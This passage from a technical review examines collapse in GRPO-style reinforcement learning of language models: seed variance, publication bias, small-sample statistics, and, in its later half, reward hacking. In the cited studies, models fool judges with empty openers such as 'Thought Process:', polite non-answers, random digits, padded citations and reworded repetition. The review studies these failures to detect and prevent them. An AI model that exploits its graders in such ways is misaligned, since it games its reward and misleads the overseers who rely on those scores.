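| Song and colleagues, main grid | Llama-3.2-3B | GRPO | 12 | 9 | Abrupt fall in reward | Yes |
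| Song and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 4 | 3 | Abrupt fall in reward | Yes |
| Liu, Li and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO | No total | 4 | Exploding gradients | No |
| VeXact team | Qwen3-30B-A3B | REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | Fall in reward | Partly; no clipping, to isolate the mismatch |
| Deng and colleagues | Four Qwen2.5 models | GRPO | 4 | 4 | Gibberish and falling reward | No, but a baseline for a fix |
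| Lee and colleagues, one set of runs | Qwen3-1.7B | GRPO with brevity rewards | 5 | 4 | Abrupt shortening | No, but a baseline for a fix |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO | No total | Several | Near-identical answers | No |
| ARC25 log | An 8B model | GRPO | No total | Several | Repetition, later gibberish | Only the later runs |
| Yu, Li and Wu | Qwen2.5-3B and 7B | GRPO and five others | 12 | 1, with Clip-Cov | Runaway length | No |
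| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | GRPO | No total | 1 | Fall in reward, spikes in entropy and gradient | No, but a baseline for a fix |
| Pant and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | GRPO | 4 | 2 | Very low final accuracy | No, but a baseline for a fix |

### Why the counts can't be pooled

In the eight rows that give a total, 33 of 54 runs collapsed (61%). This percentage mostly reflects which runs the researchers chose to make and publish.

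More than half of the 54 runs come from Song and colleagues' search for the stability boundary. For each Llama model, nine of twelve runs collapsed because most of the settings they tested lay beyond that boundary. If they had tested only the two highest learning rates, all six runs would have collapsed, and if they had tested only the lowest, one of three would have.

Four Qwen3-14B runs failed, but nobody outside the team can calculate the failure rate without knowing how many similar runs succeeded. It would be 100% if the team launched only those four, but 10% if it launched forty.

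The rows also count different events as collapse. Song and colleagues count a run only if its reward falls abruptly and severely, whereas Lee and colleagues' collapsed models still solved around 60% of the MATH500 problems. The runs differed in length too. Yu, Li and Wu's Clip-Cov run failed only after step 3,600, so they would have reported no collapses in their twelve runs if they had stopped them all at step 3,000. Deng and colleagues' plain GRPO runs all failed within 300 steps.

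### What gets published

Researchers rarely write up runs they abandoned, which makes collapse look rarer than it is. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 runs collapse, and papers report half of the healthy runs but only a tenth of the collapsed ones. Readers then see 450 healthy runs and 10 collapsed ones, a collapse rate of about 2% instead of 10%.

Papers that propose a fix for collapse, on the other hand, make it look more common, because they need a baseline that collapses. If the baseline had trained smoothly, the researchers would probably have picked a harder setting or written a different paper. In the table, 11 of the 14 runs from the VeXact, Deng, Lee and Pant papers collapsed. Yu, Li and Wu set out to compare six algorithms, and one of their 12 runs collapsed. The models and tasks also differ, but the gap is in the direction this kind of selection would produce.

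Selection can also be unintentional when results come from a single seed. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, Cao, Wen and Chen (2026) propose a method that gives more credit to rare kinds of correct solution. In their main experiments, which use seed 42, the method beat GRPO by 2.9 points on AIME problems. With two other seeds, the gains were 1.9 and 0.6 points. There is no sign that they picked seed 42 for its result, but if they had reported only that seed, the published gain would have been about 60% larger than the three-seed average.

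### The same settings with another seed

Similar runs may differ only in the random seed, in one other setting, or in the model or chip used with the same recipe. Changing only the seed shows how much the result depends on chance.

Pant and colleagues changed only the seed within each method. Besides plain GRPO, they tested two curricula that gradually move from puzzles with two numbers to puzzles with five. One follows a fixed schedule. The other, which they propose, adjusts its pace and mix of puzzles every 100 steps based on the model's accuracy. The table shows final accuracy in per cent.

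| Method | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Seed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 43.2 | 47.0 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Fixed curriculum | 44.5 | 41.9 | 19.2 | 34.3 |
| Adaptive curriculum | 45.8 | 58.9 | 25.1 | 39.9 |

The conclusion of a single-seed study would have depended on the seed. With seed 42, the three methods scored within three points of one another and showed no sign of instability, but with seed 44, plain GRPO failed and the adaptive curriculum reached more than three times its accuracy.

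Pant and colleagues describe the two weak runs as collapses, but final accuracy can't show whether a model lost earlier gains or never made any. They sampled only four answers per puzzle. If each answer had a 7.7% chance of being correct, about 73% of these groups would contain no correct answer, so a run with an unlucky start could stay at low accuracy throughout.

The two weak models also had identical accuracy at every level of difficulty. Pant and colleagues state that these were separate runs with separately saved checkpoints. Matching scores are plausible if both models had learned the same simple behavior, but the paper doesn't describe the models' outputs.

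*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports another split between seeds, in agents trained with GRPO and extra rewards for making predictions. In one setup with an 8-billion-parameter model, two of three seeds collapsed in the same early stretch of training. The third led at first and became stuck later. In the collapsed state, the model had saturated the prediction format and was receiving too little gradient from the task. The paper suggests that training has two distinct end states and that a run reaches one or the other by chance, but it calls this a hypothesis because it rests on six runs.

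Lee and colleagues also got different outcomes from two seeds under the same brevity reward, whereas the outcomes of Song and colleagues' three seeds matched one another at each learning rate. Chance therefore seems to matter much more in some setups than in others, and the reason isn't clear from these few cases.

### Seed studies without a collapse

Several GRPO studies from 2026 repeated their training with three seeds and reported no collapse.

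*QLPO* (2026), which proposes a method for shortening answers, trained two models with plain GRPO for comparison. In *WinDOM*, Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find where to click on a screenshot. All three runs started from the same weights and differed only in the random choices made during training. Cao and colleagues measured the chance of solving an AIME problem, averaged over budgets of 1 to 256 attempts.

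| Study | Model | GRPO results over three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| *QLPO* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Accuracy 68.7% ± 0.5; length 9,256 ± 1,076 tokens |
| *QLPO* | Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy 43.0% ± 0.7; length 2,095 ± 245 tokens |
| Li Chen and colleagues | Qwen3.5-2B | Highest and lowest 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 points apart on three benchmarks |
| Cao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.6%, 38.0% and 39.9% |

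In *QLPO*, accuracy barely changed between seeds, but the standard deviation of response length was about 12% of the mean for both models. A difference of a thousand tokens between two runs of the 7B model is therefore not by itself a sign of runaway length.

Li Chen and colleagues also tested one saved model three times on different H100 chips to check whether the evaluation added noise. The model got 278 of 510 items right each time, so the small differences between seeds came from training. But they compared the seeds on their best GRPO model, so these ranges might not reflect a decline later in a run.

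A small error margin in a paper may come from repeated tests of one trained model rather than separate training runs, in which case it can't show how often training collapses. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026), for example, reports GRPO's accuracy on the MATH benchmark as 76.5% ± 0.3 and mentions 16 runs on two of its benchmarks and 4 on the others. These are almost certainly repeated tests of one model, since the number of runs depends on the benchmark.

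### A different setting, model or chip

Changing one setting can have a large effect, as the grid of Song and colleagues shows, but a difference between two single runs may be due to chance. When Pant and colleagues stopped their adaptive curriculum from varying its mix of difficulties on seed 43, accuracy fell from 58.9% to 26.2%. They had chosen that seed after seeing the results, because the curriculum had changed most there. The full method's accuracy ranged from 25.1% to 58.9% across the four seeds, so the lower score is within the range seen without the change. Pant and colleagues present the comparison only as a diagnostic.

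Li Chen and colleagues trained a model to imitate a larger one, then began GRPO from either step 100 or step 900 of that training. In the run from step 900, accuracy on the OSWorld-G benchmark rose from 49.2% to 52.4%, then fell to 47.5% by the end. In the run from step 100, it reached 54.5%. The model from step 900 had lower entropy and more groups with identical rewards, much like the heavily fine-tuned coding models of Aphale and Liu. Its accuracy fell by about five points, which erased the earlier gain but was too small to count as a collapse.

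Results transfer even less well when the model changes. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, an extra training step on the agent's predictions helped a 4-billion-parameter model, but it helped or hurt an 8-billion-parameter model depending on the random seed.

A stability limit from one training setup can be misleading in another. Cao and colleagues made eight updates from each group of responses at a starting learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and multiplying the two gives $4 \times 10^{-6}$. This product is beyond the stability boundary that Song and colleagues found for their Llama models, yet Cao and colleagues report 8,000 updates per run and no collapse. They trained only a small set of added weights and lowered the learning rate over time, so the same product doesn't represent the same amount of change in the policy in both setups.

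Hardware may matter too. For language models, the closest evidence is Lu's report of a run that recovered on a different chip, but it lacks a control. A clearer example comes from *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026), which studies world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions. In one experiment, five of eight runs with identical code collapsed, while the same eight seeds never collapsed on a different task. One seed collapsed on an RTX 3080 graphics card but not on an RTX 5090. According to the paper, these comparisons don't identify which difference in training caused the collapse. World models also learn differently from GRPO-trained language models, so the five-in-eight figure can't be used to estimate how often GRPO runs fail.

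### What a few runs can rule out

Three runs without a collapse are weak evidence that a setup is safe. If each run collapses independently with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ runs all survive is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with $n$ survivals at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For three runs, $p_{\max} = 1 - 0.368 = 0.632$. If a setup collapses in 63% of runs, all three runs would still be healthy about one time in twenty.

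| Runs, none collapsed | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The three studies without a collapse include 12 GRPO runs in total. Even if all 12 runs had the same chance of collapsing, which is unlikely because they used four different models, that chance could be as high as 22%.

Small samples are just as uninformative when some runs fail. Plain GRPO on Countdown had two low scores in four runs, which is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. The fixed and adaptive curricula each had no such score in four runs. If a curriculum made no difference and two of the eight runs in its comparison with GRPO failed, both would be GRPO runs 21% of the time by chance. With eight seeds per method, four GRPO failures and no curriculum failures would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. Pant and colleagues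 do not claim statistical significance.

Agreement between seeds is more convincing when it recurs across settings. Three collapses in three runs are compatible with a true collapse rate as low as 37%. Song and colleagues found that all three runs collapsed at each of four learning rates. If the true rate were the same at all four, 12 collapses in 12 runs would be compatible with a rate no lower than about 78%.

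Larger samples require a lot of compute. Khatri and colleagues spent 16,000 GPU-hours on each of their longer comparison runs. Running one such configuration 59 times would take 944,000 GPU-hours, more than twice what their whole study used, and would rule out a collapse rate above 5% with 95% confidence only if no run collapsed. Frequent collapse takes much less compute to detect, and researchers can measure it in small models, though the rate may not carry over to large ones.

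### What a useful report would disclose

The most valuable addition to a paper would be the number of runs the team launched for each configuration, including those it stopped early or left out. The team should also say why it stopped each run early, because stopping when the reward falls is different from stopping when the computing budget runs out.

Song and colleagues define collapse before their results tables, and they say when they stopped runs and which configurations they repeated. In the main grid, they ended a run once they had identified a collapse or once the run had lasted longer than their timing rule predicted, so readers can tell how long a run had to last to count as "stable". Pant and colleagues report the result for every seed, which reveals a split that the average of 26.4% would hide. Reward curves and a few sample answers from the weak runs would have shown whether those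 models had collapsed or had never learned.

For each seed, a team should report the model, algorithm, chip, software versions and the step at which any collapse began. It should also say whether it chose the configuration before or after seeing that configuration fail. A team that proposes a fix should run the same seeds with and without the fix for equally long, and state how many other configurations it tried before finding a baseline that collapsed.

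## How collapse relates to reward hacking

A collapse counts as reward hacking only if the degenerate output earned reward. If a model starts giving empty replies and the verifier accepts them, the training algorithm is correctly optimizing a faulty reward. If empty replies spread without earning reward, the collapse has another cause, and a better verifier won't stop it.

The advantage formula makes this test precise. Suppose a share $d$ of the responses to a prompt are degenerate and earn an average reward of $r_D$, while the others earn $r_O$. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average advantage of the degenerate responses is

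$$A_D = r_D - \big[d\,r_D + (1-d)\,r_O\big] = (1-d)(r_D - r_O)$$

If 1% of responses are degenerate and receive a reward of 0.9 while the others receive 0.6, the degenerate responses have an advantage (reward minus the average) of +0.297. Updates make them more likely, and the average reward rises towards 0.9 as they spread. If they receive 0 instead, their advantage is −0.594. Updates then make degenerate responses less likely, and if they spread for some other reason, the average reward falls.

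An engineer can apply the test by flagging empty or repetitive responses and logging their average advantage. The average reward of the whole batch is a cruder measure, because a model can exploit the reward on some problems while failing on others. A positive advantage alone doesn't establish hacking, since a repetitive answer may still be correct. The engineer also needs evidence other than the reward that the response fails the intended task.

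### A judge that accepted "Thought Process:"

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a clear case of collapse through reward hacking. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with REINFORCE on 30,000 general questions. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer and replied yes (reward 1) or no (reward 0).

During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged, despite a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. Zhao and colleagues tested the trained model on 5,000 other questions. It answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of the model's responses correct.

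This run meets both conditions for hacking, because the responses contained no answer and the judge rewarded them anyway. If the model's real attempts had passed 60% of the time, the empty opener would have had the positive advantage calculated above. Someone watching only the reward would have thought the run was succeeding. The fall in length looks like the abrupt shortening that rewards for brevity can cause, but nobody had asked for short answers.

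Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such empty responses, including single punctuation marks, on a range of judges. They prompted the general-purpose models to reject unclear or incomplete solutions, but Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct still accepted "Thought process:" on 67% to 91% of questions, depending on the benchmark. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted it on 4% to 24%.

They suspect that a large judge tends to solve the problem itself and then compare its own solution, instead of the response, with the reference answer. To check this, they removed the question from the judge's prompt. They also had the judge reason before deciding and took a majority vote over five decisions. The table shows how often, in per cent, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted the ten empty responses.

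| Benchmark | Ordinary prompt | Question removed | Reasoning and majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR (general questions) | 51.4 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| NaturalReasoning (open questions) | 62.3 | 50.1 | 34.5 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 0.0 | 95.5 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 2.8 | 81.0 |
| AIME 1983–2024 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 38.1 |

Removing the question from the judge's input almost eliminated the problem in mathematics, which supports their explanation. It helped much less on NaturalReasoning, where a judge may need the question to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. The judge did slightly worse on GSM8K and MATH when it reasoned before deciding, so using more computation for each verdict isn't a reliable defence.

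The main remedy was to retrain the judge after adding 20,000 opening sentences from worked solutions, all labelled as wrong, to 160,000 existing training examples. The resulting 7B judge accepted the ten empty responses only 0.1% of the time. But a policy in training can produce responses that aren't on the list, so a test with fixed phrases can't establish that a new run would stay healthy.

### Rewards for individual steps

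A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained one on human judgements of mathematical steps. They then used it to train Qwen2.5 models with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group.

The usual method values each step as the sum of its own reward and the rewards of all later steps. Suppose two planning steps score 0.8 and 0.6, and a wrong calculation after them scores −0.2. Their values are then 1.2, 0.4 and −0.2. Ignoring the baseline, the update makes both planning steps more likely and only the calculation less likely. The model can also raise the total by adding more planning steps.

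Runs with this method collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average benchmark score had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Cheng and colleagues found that the model learned to describe how it would solve a problem without solving it.

Their alternative, PURE, values a response by its worst step. It replaces each step's reward $r_i$ with

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

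and then adds up the rewards as before. With $T = 0.1$, the wrong calculation in the example keeps almost all of its −0.2, while the rewards for planning shrink to nearly zero. All three steps now have a value of about −0.2, so the update no longer favours planning in a failed solution.

PURE delayed the hacking but did not prevent it when process rewards were the only training signal. At step 270, the process reward rose while the verifiable reward, which the team logged but didn't use for training, fell sharply. The model had begun to give replies such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every PURE experiment that used only process rewards.

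They attribute this to the process reward model, which scores a step from the question and the steps before it. Its score for "Thank you." therefore can't depend on whether that is the entire response. The worst-step rule, which values a response by its lowest-scoring step, may also favour such replies. For example, a ten-step solution with one step scoring 0.3 and nine scoring 0.9 would be worth about 0.3, while a single polite sentence scoring 0.6 would be worth 0.6.

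Adding reference answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems made training much more stable. A correct final answer to one of these problems earned an extra reward of 1. With both kinds of reward, the best checkpoint of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 53.3% over five benchmarks, compared to 49.3% with process rewards alone and 48.3% with verifiable rewards alone.

Another failed version subtracted the average step reward of the other responses at every step. If that average is 0.1, a ten-step response loses 1.0 in total and a one-step response loses only 0.1. The software used blank lines to separate steps, so the model learned to reduce the penalty by leaving them out and writing its whole solution as one step. Cheng and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but the fault was in how they calculated advantages. GRPO's length bias can similarly make wrong answers longer even though they receive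 no reward.

### Random numbers under a length reward

Mukherjee's blog post *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* reports a small run that is harder to classify. The aim was to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. A response of $\ell$ characters earned

$$r = -|20 - \ell|$$

so the best possible reward was 0, and a 100-character response earned −80. The reward ignored meaning, and any string of 20 characters would have earned the maximum.

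The model filled its 256-token limit with random numbers. Every response in a group then had the same length and the same reward, so all the advantages were zero and learning stopped. This happened within the first 1% of a single pass through the data.

The switch to random numbers may have been exploitation. A response of 256 characters earns only −236, but that may still be more than the earlier responses earned. The post gives the final length as both 256 tokens and 256 characters, which fits a model that uses one token per digit. English text of 256 tokens would have roughly 1,000 characters and earn about −980. If the early responses often reached the token limit, switching to digits would have been an easy way to cut the character count. The model would then have exploited the reward but got stuck far below the maximum reward.

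With zero advantages, only the KL penalty still affected the weights. The KL divergence, which had risen as the model changed, fell to about 0.05 and stayed there, but the reward remained flat. This may be because the penalty compares the trained and original models' predictions given the text so far. After a long string of digits, the original model would also predict more digits, so the divergence can be small even though the response is useless.

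Mukherjee suggests several ways to avoid the problem, including a larger model, a lower token limit, a stronger KL penalty and a judge that penalises incoherent text. The post doesn't report tests of any of them.

### Repetitive answers that the verifier marked correct

Cheng and colleagues also describe a collapse in which the reward played a part but may not have been the cause. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PURE's combination of process and verifiable rewards, but doubled the process rewards. Up to step 360, training was stable, and wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than correct ones. None of the correct answers was highly repetitive or reached the 8,192-token limit.

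At step 361, the verifier began to mark some long, highly repetitive responses correct. Cheng and colleagues call these responses pseudo-positive. A verifier that checks only the final answer can accept them if, for example, the model gives the right answer and then repeats itself. Rewards and accuracy dropped sharply at step 365. With one update per training step, the collapse came at most five updates after the first pseudo-positive responses. Repetition kept increasing until step 380 in both correct and wrong answers.

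They conclude that rewarding the pseudo-positive responses caused the collapse by reinforcing repetition. If so, removing the reward should have prevented it, but they report that treating these responses as wrong, with a reward of 0 instead of 1, "does not help much".

Cheng and colleagues explain this result by the limits of their repetition detector. It compares the text from different starting points in a response and measures how long the passages stay identical, so it catches only word-for-word repetition. They report that the model learned to repeat itself with near-synonyms, which the detector missed. On this account the collapse was still reward hacking, because the model had found a form of repetition that continued to earn reward.

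But the process reward could also have sustained the repetition. Changing the verifier's reward from 1 to 0 does not remove the process reward, which was twice its usual size in this run. Cheng and colleagues say their process reward model can't detect this kind of repetition because its training data contained no examples of it. A repetitive response could therefore have kept a positive advantage even after they removed its reward for correctness.

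Perhaps neither reward caused the collapse. Wrong answers were already repetitive before step 361, so looping may have been spreading for another reason and reached the correct answers last. The pseudo-positive responses would then be an early sign of the collapse rather than its cause. The timing fits both explanations, because in either case these responses would appear shortly before the reward falls.

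A better test would restart training several times from weights saved just before step 361. One run would keep all the rewards, another would remove the verifier's reward for repetitive responses, and a third would remove both the verifier's reward and the process reward for those responses. People would need to check the samples for reworded repetition. If the third run still collapsed, the reward for repetition could not be the main cause.

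### Collapse without an exploited reward

Numerical mismatch can make a model produce gibberish that receives no reward. The VeXact experiments prevented such failures by matching the software, without changing the reward, so a better verifier wouldn't have helped.

Entropy collapse can happen without reward hacking. If the model solves a problem in the same correct way every time, its answers are nearly identical, and the verifier correctly accepts them. Collapse is reward hacking only if the verifier wrongly accepts the response the model settles on. The "Thought Process:" run showed both, since almost all its responses were identical and none of them answered the question.

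The distinction is harder to draw when the reward comes from the model's own answers. Suppose a developer has no reference answers and rewards each response that matches the majority answer in its group. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer otherwise, the majority of seven responses will be right 71% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be wrong 71% of the time, so training will usually reinforce the wrong answer.

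A model rewarded for agreement among its responses could earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question. Entropy collapse would then maximize the reward, even if the answer was wrong. Once all the responses in a group agreed, their advantages would be zero, so training would not undo the collapse. Rising agreement would look like progress unless the developer checked some answers against known solutions.

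### Which verifier errors a model exploits

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) summarises conflicting results on how much harm an imperfect verifier does. Plesner and colleagues found that random errors in up to 20% of verdicts left validation reward within one point of clean training. Egashira and colleagues found that systematic errors could delay learning, stall it or cause a collapse.

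Random verifier errors are easier to tolerate because they don't favour any particular wrong response. Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 to 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, regardless of their wording. Right answers still earn 0.7 more on average, so the updates are noisier but still favour them. A judge that accepts "Thought Process:" 90% of the time instead rewards one specific wrong response, which the model can learn to give.

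Li, Pandey and Chen tested how much it matters whether a verifier accepts the same wrong answer on many problems. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a verifier that accepted the right answer and one chosen wrong answer for each. They kept the number of verifier errors fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong.

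| Wrong answer accepted on | Accepted answers that were wrong | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One problem each | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| All 64 problems | 16.0% | 84.0% |

The model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on one problem also affects its answers to others. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer on one problem and rejects it on 63, most updates make that answer less likely. If the verifier accepts it on every problem, there are no rejections to make it less likely. This helps explain why an empty opener, which can be given in response to any question, can come to dominate a model's responses.

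With the same verifier, results ranged from 2% to 56% across ten random seeds, and the 16.0% in the table is their average. At three times the learning rate, all ten seeds led to wrong answers being more common after training than before. The model had only about 100,000 parameters, so these figures aren't a basis for predicting what would happen in a large language model.

A verifier error also has no effect until the model produces a response that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a measure they call exposure:

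$$E = N \times \hat{p} \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of those responses that follow a given degenerate pattern, and FPR is the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts that pattern. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 1% of them and that the judge accepts 80% of the time has an exposure of about 2 rewarded responses per step.

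Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs that trained it with GRPO against seven judges. In all 12, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 spread rapidly.

Exposure helps explain why the same judge can fail in one run but not in another. One judge failed in one of three seeds, the only one where a pattern's exposure passed 1.92. But the runs differed by more than chance, because Lyu and colleagues had planted the patterns through fine-tuning and varied the amounts between seeds. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model contained any of the patterns, and the model exploited nothing in three control runs without planting.

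The model exploited its judge only on hard problems. GRPO gives the largest advantages to successes that are rare in their group, so an undeserved reward influences training much more when the model rarely solves the problem properly.

Based on a rough comparison with these runs, the verifier's reward alone seems unlikely to have caused PURE's fast repetition collapse, though the setups differ too much for a firm conclusion. In these runs, patterns had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before Lyu and colleagues counted them as exploited. PURE used 512 responses per step, but with its standard mix only about 51 would have come from problems with a reference answer. Even if all of those had been repetitive and accepted, they would have earned about 255 rewards over five steps.

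Reward hacking often leaves the text readable. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), models with about 4 billion parameters learned to explain why an access rule allowed or blocked a request. The researchers trained them with a form of REINFORCE that, like GRPO, compares responses within a group. They could calculate exactly which features of the request mattered.

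One verifier checked whether the features a model cited were enough to determine the decision, but didn't penalise irrelevant ones, so the model learned to cite nearly every feature. Its score from the verifier reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The explanations stayed at a normal length, so monitoring response length or searching for gibberish would not have revealed the problem.

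Another verifier checked only whether the model had named the right decision. Almost every response did and so earned the maximum reward, which made the advantages vanish and left 137 of 150 training steps with no learning signal. The true score ended at 0.714, while with the exact reward it rose to an average of 0.871 over two seeds. In Mukherjee's run, the advantages vanished at a very low reward instead. In replications, the verifier that ignored irrelevant features always did some harm, but Arunkumar and colleagues could not predict how much.

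### Why training records are not enough

The test at the start of this section requires knowing whether a response did the intended task. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that training records alone can't in general provide this. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones. If $p$ is the share of responses that the verifier accepts and $q$ is the share of those that are wrong, then the share of correct responses is

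$$p_G = p\,(1-q)$$

Suppose the share of responses that are accepted rises from 50% to 60%, while the share of accepted responses that are wrong rises from 20% to 40%. The reward has gone up, but the share of all responses that are both accepted and correct has fallen from 40% to 36%.

The proof compares two possible cases. In one, every accepted response is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so training produces the same responses, rewards and gradients. Software that uses only these records must therefore give the same answer in both cases, and that answer must be wrong in one of them. Logging entropy or KL divergence doesn't help, because their values would also be the same in both cases.

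An engineer who reads the responses may still recognise hacking, despite the proof. Anyone can see that "Thought Process:" isn't a solution, but that judgement comes from outside the training records. The objection is therefore strongest for fluent answers that contain a hidden mistake, and weakest for empty replies and gibberish. It also means that a rising reward and healthy-looking text can't rule out hacking.

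In a small experiment, Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B with GRPO to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses on test prompts, but a separate check showed that only 2.2% were correct.

They then added audits, which revealed whether an accepted response was really correct, and used the results to push the model away from the errors. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. The task was artificial, and the model had already learned both the right method and the shortcut from examples. Real audits may contain mistakes or miss some kinds of error.

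Detecting a problem takes far fewer checks than correcting it. If 5% of accepted responses are wrong, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong response. One accepted response from the finished "Thought Process:" model would have shown that something had gone wrong.

A second judge can do some of this checking when there is no exact answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions. A training judge graded the answers item by item against a list of criteria, and three stronger models checked the results. The team measured how often all three rejected an item that the training judge had newly credited.

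| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the training reward kept rising while the score from the three checkers levelled off. Between steps 200 and 450, the model lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, and this decline did not show in the training reward.

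Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without outside checkers. They gave the model the list of criteria, sampled answers, and measured how likely the same model was to write those answers without the list. In all four runs, the correlation between this measure and the checkers' score was between 0.91 and 0.97. The proof by Moya and colleagues rules out a guarantee for every possible verifier error, but it allows a useful correlation in particular runs. Mahmoud and colleagues still needed the outside checkers to find out that the measure worked.

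The stronger training judge did not fully solve the problem. Judges given the same criteria preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without them preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. An independent check can therefore miss reward hacking if it relies on the same incomplete list of criteria as the reward.
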